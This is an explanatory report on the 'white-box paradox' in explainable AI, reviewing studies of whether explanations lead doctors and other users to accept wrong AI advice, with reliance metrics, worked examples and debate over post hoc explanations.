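# The white-box paradox: when explanations increase reliance on wrong AI advice

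## What the white-box paradox is and how reliance on advice is measured

The white-box paradox is a failure of explainable artificial intelligence (AI) in which an explanation leads a person to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a radiologist reads a knee scan and correctly sees no ligament tear. A diagnostic program then reports a tear and gives as its reason a bright patch where the ligament meets the bone. The radiologist looks again, finds the patch, and changes the diagnosis to a tear. If the program had reported a tear without giving a reason, the radiologist would have kept the first reading.

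Many of the most accurate medical AI systems are black boxes, models too complex for their users to follow how an input becomes an output. Hildt (2025) observes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that users of such a system have difficulty knowing when to rely on it and when to go with their own judgement. Explainable AI (XAI) methods add an account of why the system gave an output, such as a text, a highlighted image or a set of similar cases. Some models, such as decision trees, are simple enough to inspect directly, and engineers call these white boxes. Black boxes are usually given a post hoc explanation, in which a second model approximates the behaviour of the original and may misrepresent its inner workings. The name "white-box paradox" is loose, because the paradox mostly concerns reasons and image overlays that accompany advice, not models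 that anyone can inspect.

The hope behind XAI was that people would catch more errors. *Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, describes the ideal: a user who understands the rationale for a suggestion can judge whether to follow it. If the program in the example had highlighted a smudge outside the knee, the radiologist would have had grounds to dismiss its report. But the paper also points out that separate software modules typically generate the advice and the explanation, often with different techniques. A sensible-looking explanation can therefore accompany a wrong answer.

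Designers also hoped that explanations would get people to use the tools at all. Hildt discusses a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it detected a larger share of arrests than dispatchers did, and did so faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. The alerts came without reasons. Some researchers have suggested that including reasons would increase compliance, although nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the system. Greater compliance helps when an alert is right, but an explanation that increases compliance just as much when the alert is wrong produces the paradox.

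### Automation bias

The white-box paradox is a special case of an older problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, including giving up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and to research on aviation. That research distinguished omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where they act on a wrong output, as in the white-box paradox.

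Rosbach and colleagues measured such errors in pathology. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched from their earlier answer to the system's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all the aided estimates. The mean distance between the experts' estimates and the true percentage still fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points under a ten-second limit.

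The 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review of medical studies found. However, its denominator includes cases in which wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement, because either the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among the remaining cases. On the other hand, an expert whose estimate was close to 25% might have crossed that threshold after two weeks even without advice. The screen also showed explanations, in the form of prototype images and markings on the detected cells, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that these may have increased reliance. The study had no group that saw the advice alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

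### Origin and meanings of the term

The term "white-box paradox" comes from the group around Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), a paper on doctors reading knee scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs), credits it to *The need to move away from agential-AI* (Cabitza, Campagner and Simone, 2021). The earlier paper uses the phrase once, in quotation marks and without a definition, as an example of the biases that explainable AI (XAI) can reinforce. It cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. The 2021 paper did not itself test explanations. In one of its experiments, clinicians chose between two wrong ECG diagnoses, one attributed to a colleague and the other to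 an AI. In the other, teams of students answered geography questions.

Later papers use the label in two senses. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* uses it broadly, for any "null or detrimental effect" of explanations. *The White Box Paradox in Medicine, Its Discontents and Possible Solutions*, from the same Milan group, also uses it broadly, to mean that explaining a black box may make it less useful or more harmful. *Explanations considered harmful* uses it narrowly, for cases where a plausible explanation wrongly convinces the user to follow incorrect advice. A study in which explanations made no difference would confirm the broad paradox but not support the narrow one. This report uses the narrow sense from here on.

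A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis after reading a plausible explanation for wrong advice shows automation bias, but this is the white-box paradox in the narrow sense only if the same doctor would have resisted the advice without the explanation. Since nobody can observe both outcomes for one doctor and one case, experimenters compare many decisions made with and without explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with explanations in ordinary language. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .515), and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.69 to 1.20, is compatible with a moderate fall in overriding or a small rise.

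A bad explanation may also cause the reverse error, leading people to reject correct advice. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect" and tested it with logic puzzles. They use "explainability paradox" to cover both errors. Researchers need to count the two errors separately, because one occurs only when the advice is wrong and the other only when it is right.

### The eight patterns of reliance

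*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* classifies each case by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision were right or wrong. Cabitza and colleagues connect each of the eight possible combinations with a bias or effect.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Pattern | Related bias or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency |
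| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Conservatism bias |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithmic aversion |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion |
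| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias (on later cases) |

In this table, "over-reliance" means going with the machine against one's own first judgement, which can turn out well. Most other researchers use the word only for following AI advice when it is wrong, and this report does the same except in the names of the patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, compares several of these vocabularies. What Cabitza and colleagues call beneficial over-reliance, for instance, also appears there as "correct AI reliance" and "appropriate reliance".

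The informative patterns are those in which the person and the AI initially disagree. When the person's first judgement matches the advice, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept their own opinion (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios, each running from 0 to 1, to summarise the disagreements.

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = beneficial self-reliance ÷ (beneficial self-reliance + detrimental over-reliance)

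**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = beneficial over-reliance ÷ (beneficial over-reliance + detrimental self-reliance)

RSR is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. RAIR is the share in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Cabitza's papers use the names "relative beneficial distrust" for RSR and "relative beneficial over-trust" for RAIR. (One sentence in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* matches the ratios to other abbreviations, but the formulas in the same paper confirm the pairing given here.) The white-box paradox appears as a lower RSR when the advice comes with explanations.

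Both ratios require a record of the person's judgement before they saw the advice. A human-first order of work provides this record because the person commits to a judgement before seeing the advice. In an AI-first order, the advice comes with the case, so there is no first judgement to compare. Cabitza and colleagues therefore report reliance patterns only for their human-first conditions. Rosbach and colleagues instead obtained the first judgement in a separate session.

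### A worked example

An invented set of 100 cases shows why total accuracy can hide the paradox. The doctor and the AI are both right in 64 cases and both wrong in 4. Only the doctor is right in 16 cases, and only the AI is right in the other 16, so each alone would get 80 right. In this example, the doctor never changes an answer when the two agree.

| Starting position | Cases | Finally right, advice only | Finally right, advice with explanations |
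|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Only the doctor right | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **84** | **84** |

With advice alone, RSR is 14/16, or 87.5%, and RAIR is 6/16, or 37.5%. With explanations, both are 10/16, or 62.5%. The total remains 84, so measuring only accuracy would show no effect from the explanations. But the number of correct diagnoses lost to wrong advice triples, from 2 to 6, while four other patients gain a correct diagnosis. Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, because accuracy counts a missed cancer the same as a needless follow-up scan.

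The general rule follows from adding up the rows. The number of correct final answers is the number of cases where only the human is right times RSR, plus the number where only the AI is right times RAIR, plus whatever comes from the cases where both start right or both start wrong. If explanations leave that last part unchanged, it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other:

**Change in correct answers = (cases where only the AI is right × change in RAIR) + (cases where only the human is right × change in RSR)**

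In the example this gives 16 × 0.25 + 16 × (−0.25) = 0. The same shift towards the AI's advice can lower or raise the number of correct answers, depending on whether the doctor or the AI is better at the task. If the two ratios change by the same amounts as before, but the doctor alone is right in 24 cases and the AI alone in 8, explanations reduce the number of correct answers by four, since 8 × 0.25 − 24 × 0.25 = −4. If the AI alone is right in 24 cases and the doctor alone in 8, explanations add four correct answers.

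That shift is a change in how often the doctor follows advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish this from how well a person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. In the original example, the doctor does so in 8 of the 32 disagreements without explanations and in 16 of the 32 with them, so reliance doubles from 25% to 50%. Discernment is the ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. A rough measure of it, simpler than any Guo and colleagues use, is the share of right advice the doctor adopts minus the share of wrong advice. This is 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 points without explanations and 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 points with them. By this measure, the explanations made the doctor follow advice more often without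 improving discernment.

Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by whether the advice proved right. Suppose an AI is correct nine times in ten on a certain kind of case and the doctor much less often. Following the AI is the sound choice every time, but it still counts as over-reliance when the AI is wrong and the doctor was right. A low RSR is therefore weak evidence of careless thinking. The objection has less force when RSR is used to compare advice with and without explanations. If the cases and the advice are the same and RSR falls when explanations are added, the explanations have led doctors to abandon more correct answers, however reasonable each decision was.

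Experiments do find changes like those in the invented example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who received explanations with examples had an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than participants who received no explanation (95% confidence interval). Their RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than that of participants who received explanations based on the features of the case, so this result does not show a gain over advice without an explanation.

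## Cabitza's case that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

Cabitza's argument starts from the idea that an explanation is a "metaoutput", an output that describes or supplements the system's main one (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). When a program reads an ECG as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the diagnosis is the main output. The metaoutput might be a sentence pointing out that the P waves, the small bumps that normally precede each heartbeat, are missing. The explanation can be wrong, just as the diagnosis can, and it can also be vague, empty or irrelevant to the case. The paper's title, *Painting the Black Box White*, refers to adding explanations to a black box without making it transparent.

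Cabitza also argues that explanations persuade people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto he co-wrote, attributes this acceptance to the explanation's "persuasive force". An explanation may persuade people even if it contains nothing useful. *Explanations considered harmful* cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations without any relevant information produced about as much trust as real ones.

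Explanations can expose errors only if readers can tell good explanations from bad ones. If they cannot, an explanation makes the advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong. Even a reader who spots obvious nonsense may accept wrong advice when the explanation mentions a real feature of the case.

### Two earlier experiments

Experiments outside medicine had already given some support to this view. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

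On the beer reviews and the law test, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so total accuracy barely changed. On the beer reviews it was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Cabitza's group cites this experiment in support, but explanations did not make wrong advice more persuasive in every task. On the book reviews, the same type of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they came to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on this task were easy to see.

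In *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2022) reported a pre-test in which 41 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The rate of commission errors, in which participants changed a correct "genuine" to a wrong "fake" on the AI's advice, was 21% with explanations and 10% without. The difference was not significant in this small sample (p = .09). Cabitza and colleagues later cited the work as evidence that explanations increase trust in AI and may thereby increase over-reliance. But the pre-test found no increase in trust, which averaged 4.37 on a seven-point scale with explanations and 4.44 without.

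### Doctors reading knee scans and ECGs

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* reports two experiments with doctors, designed to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation. In one, 12 radiologists from across Italy, eight of them subspecialists, judged whether each of 240 knee MRI scans showed an abnormality. A simulated AI gave advice that was right in 80% of cases. The radiologists read half the scans AI-first, with the advice on the same page as the images, and the other half human-first, making their own judgment before seeing the advice.

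In each half, 60 scans came with advice alone and 60 came with advice and an activation map, an image overlay marking the regions that most influenced a model's output. The researchers made the maps with Grad-CAM, a common method.

In the other experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena each diagnosed 20 ECGs. The simulated AI was right on 70% of them. Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned 21 readers to work human-first and 23 to work AI-first. The human-first readers wrote a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could revise their own. They then read an explanation and could revise again. The AI-first readers saw the AI's diagnosis along with the ECG and gave their own. They then read the explanation and could revise their diagnosis.

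A cardiologist wrote the explanations, but the readers believed the AI had generated them. By design, 40% were wrong or not fully relevant. The first five cases all had correct advice and correct explanations, so that early mistakes would not put readers off the system. *Painting the Black Box White*, which analyses the same ECG experiment, reports that all five simple ECGs had correct explanations, while four of the nine moderately complex ECGs and four of the six difficult ones had bad explanations.

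In the title of *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, a "ram" is an AI that gives its advice at the start, and a "hound" is one that gives it after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

### Accuracy and reliance

The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses in each condition, with 95% confidence intervals. The unaided figures come from the diagnoses that human-first readers recorded before seeing any advice.

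| Readers | Unaided | Human-first, advice only | Human-first, with explanations | AI-first, advice only | AI-first, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, less expert | 77 ± 3 | 84 ± 4 | 73 ± 5 | 81 ± 3 | 83 ± 3 |
| MRI, more expert | 81 ± 3 | 85 ± 3 | 80 ± 5 | 85 ± 5 | 86 ± 2 |
| ECG, novices | 45 ± 8 | 63 ± 5 | 67 ± 5 | 83 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| ECG, experts | 66 ± 5 | 68 ± 5 | 69 ± 4 | 82 ± 5 | 82 ± 5 |

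The worst result for explanations was in human-first MRI reading. Accuracy among the less expert radiologists was 73% with activation maps and 84% without them. Among the more expert, it was 80% with maps and 85% without. The less expert group did worse with advice and maps than unaided. In human-first ECG reading, accuracy rose slightly after the explanations. In AI-first work, explanations made little difference to accuracy in either experiment.

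Explanations did not significantly affect accuracy when both orders of work were combined (p = .095 for MRI and p = .081 for ECG), although Cabitza and colleagues classed both effects as medium to large. No pairwise comparison of MRI conditions was significant either, including human-first reading with maps versus without them.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) provides the stronger evidence for the paradox. It was significantly lower with explanations in the human-first work of both experiments, meaning that doctors changed more of their correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

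In the ECG experiment, readers also corrected significantly more of their own mistakes by following right advice (a higher RAIR), so accuracy could rise slightly while RSR fell. The explanations seem to have made readers more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the MRI experiment, radiologists who saw the maps were also significantly less likely to reach the right answer when their first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong.

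### The advantage of seeing the advice first

The order of work had a clearer effect on accuracy than the explanations did. AI-first reading was significantly more accurate in both experiments (p = .033 for MRI and p < .001 for ECG). With a system that was right 70% of the time, AI-first ECG readers reached 82% or 83% accuracy, well above what the experts in the other group achieved unaided. The AI-first ECG readers never recorded unaided diagnoses, so nobody can check whether they started at the same level as the human-first group, although the researchers had balanced the groups for expertise.

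Cabitza and colleagues had not expected this result. Earlier studies with lay people had suggested the opposite, and early advice might have been expected to stop doctors from forming their own view. The researchers suggest that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may defend it even against correct advice, or that early advice may replace a doctor's gut feeling and leave more room for deliberate reasoning. They add that doctors, unlike the lay people in the earlier studies, have long experience of computerised aids. The experiments did not test any of these ideas.

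The paper recommends some human-first work despite its lower accuracy, especially when a hospital first introduces a system and for short periods afterwards. Recording the doctor's own diagnosis lets the hospital detect automation bias and any loss of skill.

### How strong the evidence is

There are reasons to doubt that the activation maps caused all of the large fall in accuracy. Each radiologist saw maps on one set of scans and plain advice on another, so the scans with maps may have been harder. Cabitza and colleagues also estimate that the AI changed the radiologists' decisions in only about one case in 20. If the radiologists started out equally accurate on both sets, changes that rare could produce gaps of 5 and 11 points only if the great majority of them improved accuracy without maps and reduced it with maps.

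This problem affects RSR less, because RSR counts only cases where the radiologist was initially right and the AI was wrong. Still, the wrong advice may have been more convincing in one set of scans than in the other.

The ECG experiment avoids the difficulty by comparing the same reader on the same case before and after the explanation. This comes close to observing the white-box paradox directly, because it can detect when a doctor rejects wrong advice but accepts it after seeing the explanation. But the explanation always came with another chance to revise, and no group got that chance without an explanation. Some readers may have changed their minds simply because they considered the case again. RSR also depends on only six of the 20 ECGs, the ones the AI got wrong.

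AI-first work yields no RSR, so the evidence for the paradox comes only from human-first work, which proved less accurate. AI-first readers may also have followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation, but the total accuracy figures do not show whether they did.

Cabitza and colleagues call their work exploratory. They acknowledge that they had too few readers to compare levels of expertise reliably and that the doctors were playing a "serious game" without real patients. Doctors might check wrong advice more carefully if a patient's treatment depended on it, or less carefully on a busy shift. Cabitza and colleagues suggest using their effect sizes to plan larger studies and testing the results in clinical practice.

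### Whether doctors could recognise bad explanations

*Painting the Black Box White* tests the crucial claim that readers cannot tell good explanations from bad. The 44 ECG readers rated each explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness and utility. Appropriateness covered whether the explanation was relevant to the advice, plausible and correct. The three ratings were closely correlated, so Cabitza and colleagues averaged them into one measure of perceived quality.

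Readers rated correct explanations only slightly higher than wrong ones, and the difference was not significant (p = .791, effect size 0.06 on a scale where 1 would mean complete separation). They also gave similar ratings whether the AI's diagnosis was right or wrong. This fits Cabitza's argument well, since doctors who could recognise a bad explanation should have rated it less appropriate. The result is weaker evidence about doctors in general, because the eight bad explanations all accompanied moderately complex or difficult ECGs, where the readers were least able to check them.

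Perceived quality also correlated strongly with trust in AI at the end of the experiment (0.71, p < .001), but only weakly with trust at the start (0.27, p = .086). Cabitza and colleagues infer that explanations influence trust, and that readers did not rate them highly just because they already trusted AI. But trust could have grown for another reason, such as the run of correct advice early in the session, and then raised the ratings. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

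If persuasive explanations do harm, people who rate them highly should more often abandon correct diagnoses after reading them. The correlation between perceived quality and such harmful changes was 0.39, but it was not significant (p = .077), so the link remains unproven. The correlation with helpful changes, from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one, was 0.52 and significant (p = .025). The two correlations are too close to establish that well-rated explanations help more than they harm.

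After reading the explanation, doctors changed their diagnoses significantly more often when the AI's diagnosis was right than when it was wrong (p < .001). This result fits less well with the idea that explanations persuade equally well whether the advice is right or wrong. The correctness of the explanation made no significant difference on its own (p = .791), but doctors changed their diagnoses most often when both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were right. They may have been unable to judge the explanations but still had some sense of which diagnoses fitted the ECG.

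Novices rated the explanations significantly higher than experts did, and only the novices' trust rose significantly during the experiment. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped novices notice ECG features that they could not interpret alone. Because novices know less, they can learn more from a good explanation but are also less able to reject a bad one.

### Bad explanations for correct advice

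Cabitza's group then tested the reverse error, the rejection of correct advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. It gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, with a correct explanation for seven and a misleading one for six. The misleading explanations gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. In one puzzle, the right answer was to remove "flowers" from a list because the other words were names of flowers. The simulated ChatGPT gave that answer but said the other words were colours.

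The students were significantly less accurate when correct answers came with misleading explanations than with correct ones (p < .001). The effect was large, since a randomly chosen accuracy score from the correct-explanation condition would be higher than one from the misleading-explanation condition 79% of the time. Students who did poorly overall lost more accuracy than those who did well (p = .04). The students' confidence was not significantly lower with misleading explanations (p = .086), from which Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading.

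That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy. The AI's answer was right in every case in this comparison, so students who were fully convinced by the misleading explanations would have followed the advice and been correct. At least some students probably found the explanations unconvincing and rejected good answers along with them. This supports the concern about bad explanations, but it also suggests that people sometimes notice when an explanation is bad, contrary to a strong version of the claim that they cannot.

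The comparison also used different puzzles in the two conditions. Cabitza and colleagues reply that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so the true effect may be larger than the one they measured. But no group saw the advice alone, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from misleading explanations doing harm and how much from correct ones helping. *Don’t be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) included an advice-only group in a study where 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. When the advice was correct, people given wrong explanations were less accurate than people given correct ones (86.0% against 92.5%, p = .021), but not significantly less accurate than people given advice alone (87.9%).

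## The case for explanations that users can check, and the case for validation instead

In response to results like Cabitza's, some researchers blame the kind of explanation used, and argue that people would reject more wrong advice if explanations made the errors easier to see. Others argue that doctors should trust a system because it has performed well in tests, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs.

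### When people check advice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's advice, which takes almost no work, or can check it or solve the task alone. People weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them, though not always consciously. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking substantially easier.

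The paper puts this in words, but a simple inequality expresses the main idea. Checking is worthwhile if:

**chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check corrects the error × value of a right answer > cost of checking**

Suppose the advice is wrong one time in five, a check always corrects the error, and a right answer earns 50 cents. The check is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth only a fifth of a cent.

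Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. The reviews that Bansal and colleagues used may have been so easy to judge that an explanation saved no work. For the law test, checking the written arguments may have taken as much effort as answering the questions.

They tested the account on 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Random guessing would match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time.

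In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in hard mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in easy (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. The estimated reduction in hard mazes was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. In medium mazes it was 0.92, with an interval of −0.31 to 2.08, so a benefit is still possible.

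The form of the explanation also mattered. People over-relied on the AI more when its path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which was tedious to check, than when the path was highlighted. Over-reliance with the list was no different from over-reliance with suggestions alone, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes wrong suggestions more persuasive. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version, and each received just three wrong suggestions.

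Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance among 114 participants. In a final study of 76 people, participants were willing to give up more pay for highlighted paths than for written directions.

### From mazes to medical images

Users can verify a highlighted path through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which is faster than searching a large maze themselves. An activation map offers no comparable proof that a diagnosis is right. It may expose a gross error, like the smudge outside the knee, but if it highlights the ligament, the radiologist still has to decide whether the ligament is torn, which was the original task. In that case, the map helps the radiologist find where to look faster but hardly improves the chance of catching a wrong diagnosis.

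Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether their results extend to medicine or to image highlights of this kind. They also deliberately used perfect explanations, which real systems rarely provide.

Evidence from medical imaging supports their caution. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In 37 of them, the explanations were activation maps or similar markings. Clinicians generally liked these explanations, but the better-controlled studies rarely found that they improved decisions. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with the prediction and an image overlay. The gain from the overlay was not significant, and 31% of the changes the overlay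 prompted were mistakes.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce the acceptance of wrong advice. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both studies that reported a benefit came from Cabitza's group, which had replaced the usual single recommendation with other formats. Much of the evidence is also weak, since 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians.

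### Arguments for both diagnoses, and similar cases

In the group's "judicial" format, the system argues for each of two possible diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor, as opposing lawyers leave it to a judge. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested it in *From Oracular to Judicial*. *How to Explain in XAI?*, by co-author Fregosi, describes the experiment, in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. They diagnosed each image alone, then saw two activation maps, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture.

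Overall accuracy was no worse than in unaided reading. It rose significantly among experienced clinicians (p = .045) but not among less experienced ones. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that weighing two explanations may have been too demanding for the less experienced group.

Fregosi mentions only a comparison with unaided reading, so the result does not show that arguing both sides reduces over-reliance. (Ud Din and colleagues say the study compared the format with single recommendations and had a sample of ten.) In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a study that does compare the judicial format with single recommendations, but they were still collecting data in 2025. All participants complete the single-recommendation cases first, so practice could favour the judicial format. Fregosi nevertheless expects single recommendations to produce higher accuracy,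 because they leave less ambiguity, and expects the judicial format to give doctors a stronger sense that the decision is their own.

Cabitza's group has also shown doctors similar past cases instead of a verdict. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy among 16 participants rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with the clearest gains among specialists. Formats without a verdict avoid the white-box paradox in the narrow sense, because they give doctors no wrong advice to follow. But a misleading example or a persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis could still lead a doctor to abandon a correct first judgement.

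Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples more promising than image overlays. Their strongest evidence is a study of 118 people, in which altered images showing what would have changed the AI's answer outperformed overlays. But the study measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, not safety, and its participants were not experts.

### Counter-explanations and contrasts

Another approach keeps the recommendation but adds reasons to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. For each of 30 decisions, participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

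Whenever their trust was high, some participants received a counter-explanation that gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, such as another possible diagnosis. In high-trust cases where the person and the AI had disagreed, these participants over-relied on the AI 10–23% less and were 8–20% more accurate than people who received no counter-explanations. Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared every time. Explanations supporting the AI's answer reduced doctors' accuracy when they appeared every time, but improved it in low-trust cases when they appeared only in those cases.

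These results come from groups of 20 doctors or 30 lay people, and the method would be hard to use in a hospital. It requires a measure of trust before each case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately from behaviour alone. Their participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas doctors in a hospital may wait weeks for it. The content of the counter-explanations may not have been essential, because lay people with high trust also made better decisions after a forced ten-second pause.

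Showing users an alternative to the AI's choice does not always reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied 628 people who chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional characters. One-sided explanations gave reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations argued that it was better than an option many people would pick. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Even those who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs followed it 59% of the time.

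Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the AI's choice was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was even worse, so comparing the two carefully could not lead to the right answer. They also suggest that explanations directed at a person's own choice were especially persuasive. The judicial format differs in both respects because it argues for both options and one of them is correct. Contrastive explanations did help people learn. On later questions without AI, participants who had read them scored 47%, compared with 39% for those who had read one-sided explanations.

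### In defence of imperfect explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be partly wrong, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that the explanations are approximate but argues that they are still useful. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons anyway. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how an output would change if the patient's data changed, and so decide how much weight to give the output. The explanation can also help the doctor justify a decision when combined with information about how developers built and tested the system.

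Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with image overlays than with the AI's output alone. With the overlays, the radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Image overlays can therefore help users tell right advice from wrong in some conditions, but Hatherley and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand those conditions well.

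The comparison with human experts is less reassuring about the white-box paradox. Hatherley and colleagues concede that human explanations also promote overconfidence, and see no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. But doctors can't question an activation map the way they can question a colleague who gives a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis. To limit over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues recommend making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, or showing them several recommendations instead of one.

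### Trust based on tested performance

In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that post hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a black box works. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they also warned that changing a few pixels in an image could produce contradictory results. For decisions where fair procedure is essential, such as allocating scarce dialysis machines, they preferred models simple enough to inspect, even if they were somewhat less accurate.

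As Hatherley and colleagues recount, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues distinguished explanations from justifications in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. An explanation of why a program reported a torn ligament does not establish that the ligament is torn.

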